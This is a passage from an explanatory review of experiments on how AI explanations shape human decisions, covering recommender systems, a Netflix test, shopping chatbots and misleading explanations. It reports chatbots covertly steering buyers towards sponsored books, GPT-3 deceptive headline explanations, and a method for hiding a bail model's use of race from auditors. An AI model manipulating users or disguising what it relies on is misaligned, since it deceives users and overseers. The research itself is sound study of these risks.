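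Nobody in the experiment watched a recommended film, so there was no second rating. The survey's question about effectiveness asked whether the text helped people judge how much they would like the film, the kind of question that Tintarev and Masthoff had criticised. Their study of camera buyers shows why the answers are hard to interpret. Nearly all the buyers who saw personalised explanations felt able to give a rating, but those ratings were off by almost two points on average.

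In *The persuasive role of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Gkika and Lekakos based film explanations on six principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocity, scarcity, authority, social proof, liking and commitment. All six improved people's view of the recommended film. Authority (an expert's approval, for example) and social proof (the fact that many others like something) seemed to work best. Petty and Cacioppo expect people to rely on cues like these when they cannot or do not want to weigh the arguments. For films, such cues may be reasonable evidence, since a film that many people like is more likely than most to please the next viewer.

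People may not know which of these techniques work on them. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with music recommendations in which participants were poor at judging which kind of reason would persuade them most. This is a problem for any service that chooses its explanations by asking users what they prefer. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports that when ter Hoeve and colleagues surveyed readers of the Dutch news site Blendle, the readers wanted explanations but had no particular preference for any kind.

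Wardatzky and colleagues reviewed 124 papers, published between 2017 and 2022, that tested recommendation explanations on people. The participants often differed from the people who would use such a system, and the methods varied too much for the reviewers to combine the results in a meta-analysis. These papers therefore can't be used to estimate the average effect of explanations on what people buy or watch.

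### Tests on live platforms

Companies can avoid the problem of unusual participants by testing explanations on their own customers. In an *A/B test*, a company gives a random group of users one version of its service and the rest another, then compares what they do. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week A/B test on Netflix's mobile app with tens of millions of members. Some members saw no explanations, while others saw sentences that compared a recommended title with one they had already watched. For example, one sentence described a holiday romance as "much like *My Secret Santa*".

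A language model wrote the sentences, and other language models judged them against three criteria that Netflix has not published. The judging models had learned from about 900 examples that people had labelled good or bad. If a sentence failed, the first model tried again with the judge's reason in its prompt, up to three times, and the system dropped any sentence that still failed. Kong and colleagues consider showing a bad explanation worse than showing none.

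Members who saw explanations spent a larger share of their viewing on titles they had not watched before than members who saw none, and more of their sessions went from browsing to playing something. A test with so many members can detect very small changes, so the explanations may not have changed many individual choices. On a service of Netflix's size, though, even a small change adds up to many viewings.

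This is strong evidence that explanations can change what people do outside the laboratory. However, the sentences tested had passed the company's checks, and a service that showed every first draft might get a different result. The result also doesn't depend on the sentences being faithful to how the system chose its recommendations. The system wrote each sentence for a title, not for a particular member, and a separate model then picked the sentence that suited the member best. Because many people share the same sentence, it is unlikely to describe the calculation that recommended the title to any one of them.

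The test also leaves open whether members enjoyed what they watched. It recorded only the first decision, to watch a title, so titles that disappointed members still counted as viewing. Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, treated a person's likelihood of checking out an item as a decision in its own right when they tested explanations such as "X, Y and 2 friends like this" on 237 users of a music recommender. Netflix has some reason to care whether members enjoy what they watch, because disappointed members can cancel their subscriptions, but many would take longer than five weeks to do so.

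Short tests can miss changes in the recommender system as well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a large field experiment, concludes that standard A/B tests usually measure immediate responses and so overlook how users and the system later react to each other. A recommender learns from what people watch, so if an explanation persuades someone to play an unfamiliar documentary, the system may recommend more documentaries even if the person didn't like the first one.

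### AI shopping assistants

The Netflix sentences supported whatever the recommender had already picked. A shopping assistant built on a language model can discuss several products with a customer, and its owner can tell it which ones to favour. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far such an assistant could shift people's choices. They asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants believed they would receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

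The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. This partly solves the problem that a purchase has no right answer. Sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, so people choosing without influence would have picked one about 20% of the time. Any rate well above that must come from how the system presented the books.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

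| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

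The clearest comparison is between the second and third rows. Both groups talked to a chatbot that put sponsored books first, and the only difference was what it wrote about the books. Persuasive text raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Results did not differ significantly between the five language models.

The warning and labels made little difference. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the groups being compared were recruited about three weeks apart. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. A label identifies a sponsored book but does not show that the lukewarm description of the book beside it is part of the advertisement.

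Such descriptions may have mattered a good deal. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others, and they often added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more of this. Superlatives were not linked to users' choices, perhaps because the chatbots used them for nearly every sponsored book. Because the chatbots chose their own tactics, something else in the conversation may have led to both the caveats and the choice. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, so checking each sentence for errors would have caught little of the bias, as with the navigation agent that gave true but irrelevant reasons for a slower route.

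Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their books by offering them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with the advice should have been more likely to take the money. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group took the dollar. So people valued the sponsored books about as much as the others, but did not value either very highly. They also had not read the books, so the offer could not replace a second rating.

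After choosing, participants learned which books had been sponsored and could change their minds. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. The five-point drop is roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book. The rest kept their choice even though they now knew someone had steered it, either because they really wanted the book or because they did not care enough to reconsider.

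People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it. The seller's gain is much clearer. If each sponsored sale brought in an extra $2, persuasive text would earn about $69 more per hundred shoppers than neutral descriptions in the same chatbot, even if every buyer was disappointed with the book. That disappointment would cost the seller money only if buyers returned the book or shopped elsewhere the next time.

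## Experiments that compare AI advice with and without an explanation

When a task has known answers, such as whether a student passed a course, researchers can see whether an explanation led people to accept a right answer or a wrong one. In the usual experiment, everyone sees the same AI answers, but only some people, chosen at random, also see explanations. If the two groups' behavior differs by more than chance would produce, the explanations are the likely cause.

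The measured effect of an explanation depends on what the comparison group sees. Some researchers show this group only the AI's prediction, while others add the AI's confidence, which may already help people decide which answers to doubt. Besides its content, an explanation gives people more to read, more time with the case and an impression that the system has reasons for its answer. A comparison of two groups measures only the combined effect of these influences.

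### Early experiments and meta-analyses

Several early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the participants. In one study, people sorted real hotel reviews from fake ones with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. With such an AI, anything that makes people accept more of its answers is likely to raise their accuracy.

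Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 people with AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. In the third, they answered law-school admission questions, and the explanation was a short argument for the AI's answer. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation.

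Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. With beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. But with the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

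One of the researchers, not the AI, prepared the arguments for the law-school answers. The researcher shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same tone and at the same length. Participants therefore could not identify a wrong answer by how well its argument was written and had to find the flaw in its logic.

Book reviews were an exception: explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes in this task were easy to see, and that people relied on it less after noticing some of them. The researchers also tried highlighting words supporting the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with those uncertain answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve. In the review tasks, 18 of the 25 uncertain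 answers were right, so doubting all of them would have done more harm than good.

A meta-analysis pools studies to detect effects that are too small for any one of them to detect. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled eleven comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations, drawn from nine articles and covering 999 observations. On average, accuracy was 0.07 standard deviations higher with explanations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). Schemmer and colleagues excluded the experiments by Bansal and colleagues because they counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation.

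The results varied so much that Schemmer and colleagues expect the effect in a new study to lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. One of the nine articles, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), contributed both a gain and a loss. When its participants guessed people's incomes, they were right 73% of the time with rules that explained the AI's predictions and 70% without them. When they guessed whether defendants would reoffend, they were right 60.0% of the time with the rules and 63.9% without them.

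Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in the comparison of AI advice with and without explanations. Adding explanations improved task performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is a little under one point. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting, but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with the lowest. The effects of feature attributions, similar examples and *counterfactuals*, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, did not differ significantly.

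Both meta-analyses pool accuracy, which does not measure how convincing the explanations were, because it can stay the same when people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Haag also searched for the older kinds of explanation, not specifically for the fluent text that language models now write.

### Neutral and persuasive text

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by a language model on 320 people recruited online. Half of them guessed whether a person earned more than a certain amount, based on facts such as age, education and marital status. The others guessed whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, based on facts such as study time and absences. The language model GPT-4o supplied predictions, which were correct about three-quarters of the time for incomes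 and two-thirds of the time for students.

For each task, one group of 40 saw only predictions, and three groups of 40 also saw explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same facts but changed the final instruction to ask for neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive text. The three versions were similar in length and reading difficulty. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

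Marusich and colleagues preregistered their main predictions, which were that more persuasive text would raise the acceptance rate and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The acceptance rate did differ, but neutral text raised it most, and only neutral text differed significantly from AI predictions shown without an explanation. The increase with persuasive text was smaller and not statistically significant, and acceptance was lower still with the extreme version. The researchers also found no evidence that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

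The other results are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after seeing the data, so they are better treated as leads than as confirmed findings. Much of the rise in acceptance came from people accepting wrong predictions. People who saw predictions without explanations accepted right ones more often than wrong ones, and this gap was smaller among people who saw explanations.

Marusich and colleagues also counted how many people did better than the AI. Someone who accepts every prediction gets the same score as the AI, so a person has to reject some of its wrong predictions to do better.

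| What people saw | People who beat the AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 24 of 80 | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 | 23.8% |

The differences are not statistically significant, with 49 of 160 people in the first two groups and 37 of 160 in the other two.

The lack of a difference in accuracy is also better evidence against a large gain or loss than against a small one. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people with an explanation accept five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong answers, their accuracy should rise by two points. An experiment with 80 people in each condition could easily miss that.

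Marusich and colleagues suggest that acceptance may have tapered off because people did not find the extreme text convincing. Its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. The feedback after each decision could also have taught them that an enthusiastic argument can accompany a wrong prediction. People who read the extreme text took much longer to decide, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

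The explanations appeared word by word, and people could answer only once the text was complete. This gave them more time to look at the facts of the case than people who saw a bare prediction, and the extra time could have affected their decisions regardless of what the explanation said.

### Advice about used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that explanations slightly improved accuracy. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs and a list of specifications, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

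The experiment varied whether participants saw a written explanation of the advice, and whether they saw only the model's overall verdict or also what it had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half the participants received each addition. The table shows how often people followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
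|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only, when the two assessments agreed | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Both assessments as well, when they agreed | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Overall verdict only, when the two assessments disagreed | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Both assessments as well, when they disagreed | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People followed correct advice significantly more often when it came with an explanation. They also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.4%, which was statistically significant on the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had registered in advance but would not have been on a two-sided test.

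The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not good evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Mishra and colleagues attribute it to people following the AI more often in general. Anyone who had followed all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, well above the average in every group. When people overrode the AI, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

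The separate assessments show more clearly that extra information can convince people without helping them find errors. When the assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, people who could see this followed correct advice more often but caught fewer mistakes. The researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the verdict was correct. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both. Seeing the assessments disagree made almost no difference to what people did.

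These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because only eight cars had wrong advice with matching assessments and only eight had wrong advice with conflicting ones. Disagreement between assessments may also be a better warning sign in real systems than in this experiment, which balanced the cases so that disagreement did not indicate whether the advice was wrong.

### People with and without experience of AI

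People may differ in how easily explanations convince them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw which facts had counted most, with the same information presented as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

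The table shows how often people who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Experience with AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience with AI were almost as likely to give up a correct answer as an incorrect one. People with experience were harder to mislead, but they also kept their own wrong answer about half the time when the AI was right, so some of the difference may be due to general scepticism. The researchers did not determine who had experience, so other differences between the groups, such as education, could also explain the result.

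The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, though the margin of error ran from roughly 2 to 22. This comparison also departs from the usual design because the groups with no explanation and with highlighting took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had chosen the AI's answers themselves. The groups with text and bar charts saw a real model's answers. The AI was equally accurate in both rounds but may have been wrong about different students.

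Spillner and colleagues changed their planned analysis when they found that many people barely read the explanations. They had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that case missed the instruction. The case was the easiest of the set, and the AI's answer matched everyone's own first choice. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it did not. This suggests that they paid less attention to explanations that supported what they already thought, which would make it especially hard to catch mistakes they shared with the AI.

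### Confidence in energy forecasts

An explanation can also make someone more confident in a decision without changing it. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues looked for this effect in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results can only suggest how people might respond.

In one experiment, the judges estimated how far each forecast was from the real figure, choosing from four ranges. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

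| What the judges saw | Correct range | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and data | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The same, with an explanation of that forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| The same, with an explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The right explanation produced a small but statistically significant increase in confidence. The explanation for the wrong week raised confidence almost as much, but that increase fell just short of significance. The presence of a text may therefore have mattered more than its content, as in the photocopier experiment. In another of the experiments, adding an explanation to the same data did not significantly raise confidence.

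Lukassen and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave the forecasting program false figures for past electricity use, too low in the cold season and too high in the warm one. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations described how the program had used the figures but did not indicate that the figures were strange for the season. An explanation can therefore describe a calculation accurately and still distract people from the bad data behind it.

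### Tasks in which explanations helped

Other experiments have found clear benefits from explanations. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, built an artificial forest at an Austrian media art festival and had 328 visitors hunt for mushrooms with a tablet. An app identified the mushrooms from photographs and advised whether they were edible. Some visitors saw only the app's answer, while others also saw visual explanations, including a feature attribution and pictures of similar mushrooms. Visitors who saw explanations judged more accurately which mushrooms were edible and made better decisions about which to pick. Their trust in the app did not differ significantly from that of the other visitors.

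The festival result matched people's decisions in an earlier online experiment with 410 participants, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, so the unusual setting probably doesn't fully explain it. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, an experiment with 501 people, compared three kinds of visual explanation for the same task. Pictures of similar mushrooms improved decisions the most.

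Explanations have also helped trained workers. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Those who saw explanations had a median error rate one-fifth that of those who saw only the AI's answers. In the published version, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, the gain from heat maps was 7.7 percentage points. Radiologists who looked for lung lesions in X-rays also did better with heat maps.

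One difference between these tasks and the ones in which explanations did not help is that people could look at the evidence. A heat map can direct a factory worker to a possible scratch, and the worker can then see whether it is real. A mushroom hunter can compare the pictures on the tablet with the mushroom itself. In the student task, the explanation discussed facts that were already on the screen, and checking them could not reveal whether the student had passed. This difference is consistent with the result for book reviews, where people could recognise the AI's mistakes by reading the review, and with the meal experiment, in which pictures of similar meals helped people notice the AI's mistakes.

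This account comes from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in their participants and AI systems. Pictures can mislead people too, since an AI that mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma can support its answer with pictures of real melanomas. Haag found no significant advantage for any kind of explanation across many tasks. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared kinds of explanation directly in *Fool Me Once?* and found that text explanations of chest X-rays led healthcare workers to rely too much on the AI, and that adding heat maps reduced the problem. The form of an explanation may matter less than whether it directs people to evidence they can understand and check.

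### Participants, stakes and models

Most of these experiments recruited people online for short, low-stakes tasks. Mishra and colleagues paid everyone £2.50 however well they judged the cars, so following bad advice did not reduce their pay. The mushroom hunters were playing a game and faced no risk of poisoning. Low stakes are unlikely to explain all the results, though. Bansal and colleagues paid for each correct answer and added a bonus for high accuracy, which people judging reviews could not earn by accepting everything the AI said. Even so, their participants accepted more wrong answers in two of the three tasks when they saw explanations.

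The language models in these experiments are no longer current. Marusich and colleagues generated their predictions and explanations with GPT-4o in March 2025. They later gave newer models the same instructions and got similar enough output that they did not expect very different results, but they did not test the new text on people. The same rise in acceptance would do more good with a more accurate AI, but people may also find its mistakes harder to recognise.

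The explanations were also fixed text or pictures, so participants could not ask why a student's absences mattered or what would change the prediction. A conversation might help people find the weak point in an argument, but it would also give the system more chances to persuade them, as the shopping chatbots did.

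## Experiments that use false, empty or manipulated explanations

The quality of an AI's explanations tends to vary with the quality of its answers. If people reject a wrong answer that came with a weak explanation, researchers can't easily tell whether the answer or the explanation led them to reject it. Some experimenters therefore control the explanation themselves. They can show everyone the same answer but give some people an informative explanation and others an empty one, or attach a false explanation to a right answer.

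### Empty and invented reasons

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned a diet for an imaginary mother. She wanted to lose weight, but she disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if that would not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

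Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real explanations, which described how the app turned the mother's age, weight and height into calorie and nutrient targets, and how certain its recommendation was. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. Eight of the ten people with placebic explanations agreed that the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand, as did nine of the ten with real ones.

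With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more people about 9% of the time. The placebic text about the meals also gave people some information, because it promised them the best result with the recommended meal. Only the stated reason, that the algorithm had calculated this, was uninformative. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother.

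An explanation can also contain plenty of detail that has nothing to do with the model. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) called such explanations *bogus*, meaning plausible but entirely unfaithful to the model. In an experiment that preceded their study of student dropouts, 80 people listened to clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. The researchers had made up these predictions so that exactly half were right.

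Half the participants also saw explanations. To produce these, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why. In one explanation, ChatGPT described a line from an Austrian song as a sign of determination that would appeal to many people, and praised the singer's emotive delivery. The AI supposedly based its predictions on only the artist, country and lyrics, so it could not have taken the singing into account.

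People adopted the AI's answer in only about 8% of disagreements, whether or not they saw the bogus explanations. Seven people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten without. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations gave slightly higher ratings. None of these differences was statistically significant. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, most called them at least somewhat plausible, and nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known.

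Participants may have been reluctant to give up their first answers. They were also right 63% to 70% of the time on their own, so it made sense to ignore an AI that was right half the time. In the same team's later study of student dropouts, text explanations greatly increased the odds that participants would switch their answers. A plausible reason may sway people more when they are less sure of their own view, but the two studies differed in too many ways to confirm this.

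Explanations can also make a system look worse. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) gave people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or did not. People who saw the explanations that did not make sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, and that meaningful ones did not make people trust a bad classifier.

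These results are consistent with the meal experiment if people mostly react to visible faults. The explanation "Because the algorithm calculated it" has no visible fault. A heat map that marks the background instead of the animal looks like a mistake, and people may conclude that the classifier makes many others.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI gives the right answer for the wrong reason. They asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without help, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always right, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

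An incorrect explanation described features that the building had but attributed them to the wrong style. For example, an Art Nouveau building could be labelled correctly but given a reason that applied to Art Deco. People needed to know something about the styles to spot the error, because the photograph did show the features described. They could open a short description of each style while they worked.

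After the last buildings, participants described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. Each group in the table had 40 people.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Bare prediction | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
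| Correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The AI was always right, so people's accuracy with its help equals the rate at which they accepted its answers. They accepted significantly fewer answers with incorrect explanations than with correct ones, so the incorrect explanations were less convincing. But acceptance with incorrect explanations was only about two percentage points lower than with no explanation, a difference well within chance.

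When people described the styles, those who had read incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only the answers. They had classified about as many buildings correctly, but some had apparently learned to recognise the styles by the wrong features. An acceptance rate cannot detect this harm, because every answer that people accepted was right. People who had read correct explanations also scored slightly lower than those who had seen only the answers.

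It is less clear whether the incorrect explanations made people worse at classifying buildings on their own. The group with incorrect explanations was about nine points less accurate than the group with correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). In a 2024 preprint, Spitzer and colleagues counted this result as support for their hypothesis that incorrect explanations damage people's skill. In the published version, they say that the data do not support it, although the abstract still describes "impaired procedural knowledge". People who had seen incorrect explanations were about as accurate as those who had seen predictions without explanations, and more accurate than those who had received no help. Each person classified only six buildings in this part, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of skill.

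### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested reasons that supported wrong answers, whereas the building experiment gave a wrong reason for a right answer. They call feedback deceptive if it describes a false headline as true or a true headline as false, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

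In the experiment, 589 people in the United States each read 20 headlines and rated them from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could change their answer. Some people saw only a label, such as "This is false". Others saw the label followed by "because" and an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, the most advanced language model available at the time of the experiment. They gave it each headline and had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…", so one of the two explanations was always deceptive.

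The table gives the average ratings after feedback, calculated from the paper's regression.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

With honest feedback, people rated true headlines about two points more believable than false ones. Deceptive labels nearly removed this difference, and adding deceptive explanations reversed it, so that people found the false headlines slightly more believable. Most of the effect came from the label. Compared with an honest label, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. Adding the explanation moved each rating another quarter of a point in the same direction.

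The paper itself gives larger figures for true headlines, with a drop of 1.72 for the label and a further 0.72 for the explanation. In the regression, however, these are *interaction terms*, which show how much an effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. The effect of a deceptive label on true headlines is therefore 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01. For the explanation, the paper reports that it raised belief in false headlines by 0.32, but that figure too is an interaction term, which compares deceptive feedback with honest feedback. Adding all the terms that involve the explanation gives

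false headlines: −0.07 + 0.32 = +0.25

true headlines: −0.07 + 0.22 + 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.25.

The explanation still had an effect, but a much smaller one than the published figures suggest. Another 610 people rated trivia statements in the same way. Deceptive labels changed their beliefs even more than those of the people who read headlines, but explanations made no significant difference. People may have had so little basis for judging the trivia that the label alone changed their beliefs.

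Danry and colleagues also report that people changed their ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, and conclude that the deceptive ones were more persuasive. They had not preregistered this comparison, and it favours deceptive explanations because people whose first impressions are roughly right have more room to move away from the truth than towards it. For example, someone who rates a false headline 2 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. Such people will therefore change their ratings more after wrong feedback, even if the two explanations are equally well argued.

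Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they could be true without the label being true. For example, an AI might say that vaccine production is the main cause of climate change because it involves two particular chemical processes. Even if vaccine production does involve both processes, they may not contribute much to warming. For false headlines, invalid explanations were less convincing than valid ones, by about a quarter of a point when the relevant terms are added together. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference. So readers sometimes noticed faulty logic, but that would not help them spot a valid argument with false premises.

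The experiment gave little sign that particular kinds of people were safe from deceptive explanations. Participants answered three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that comes quickly to mind. Their scores were not significantly related to how much deceptive feedback swayed them, with or without an explanation. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation. These analyses were exploratory, and three questions measure reflection only roughly. People also rated their knowledge after reading the feedback, so a convincing explanation could have made them feel better informed.

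The explanations were better than typical GPT-3 output. The researchers generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, then ranked them by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated words. After checking the facts and logic, they kept 28 headlines with one explanation of each kind. The results therefore show what selected text from an old model could do. Newer models write more fluently and would probably need less selection, but the experiment did not test them. It also measured only belief, since nobody had to share a headline or make a decision based on it.

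### Hiding what a model relies on

The headline explanations misled people about a single claim, but an explanation can also mislead people about a whole system, such as a bail-advice program that a court is considering using. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that labelled defendants as risky or not risky, partly by race and gender. One of its rules labelled a Black man who did not pay rent as risky.

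They then generated rules to explain the model. These rules left out race and gender and mentioned features that people expect in bail decisions, such as previous jail time and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice who saw this explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model's own rules. The ratio may be so large partly because few experts would trust a bail model that openly uses race.

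The misleading rules could still predict the model's labels well. Researchers often judge such an explanation by its *fidelity*, the share of cases where its rules give the same output as the model. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful, because two sets of rules can give the same outputs while using different features. If nearly all the defendants in one racial group also share some combination of housing, education and criminal record, a rule about that combination can give much the same outputs as a rule about race.

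Lakkaraju and Bastani worked out when this is possible. Call an explanation acceptable if it includes the features people expect and leaves out the ones they would object to. An acceptable but misleading explanation exists if

L + 2ε<sub>R</sub> + ε<sub>A</sub> ≤ ε<sub>+</sub>.

Here L is the share of cases in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the original model. ε<sub>R</sub> is the share in which the best acceptable model, one that does not use race or gender, disagrees with the original model. ε<sub>A</sub> is the extra disagreement from applying the same restriction to the explanation of the acceptable model, and ε<sub>+</sub> is the most disagreement that people will tolerate. For example, if L is 3%, ε<sub>R</sub> is 2% and ε<sub>A</sub> is 1%, the left side is 8%, so anyone willing to accept an explanation that is wrong in 10% of cases could be misled.

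Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match the model in every case and still hide the features the model uses, so a high fidelity score does not rule out a misleading explanation. To find out whether the bail model used race, someone would have to examine the model itself, or change a defendant's race and see whether the label changed.

### Explanations designed from people's behaviour

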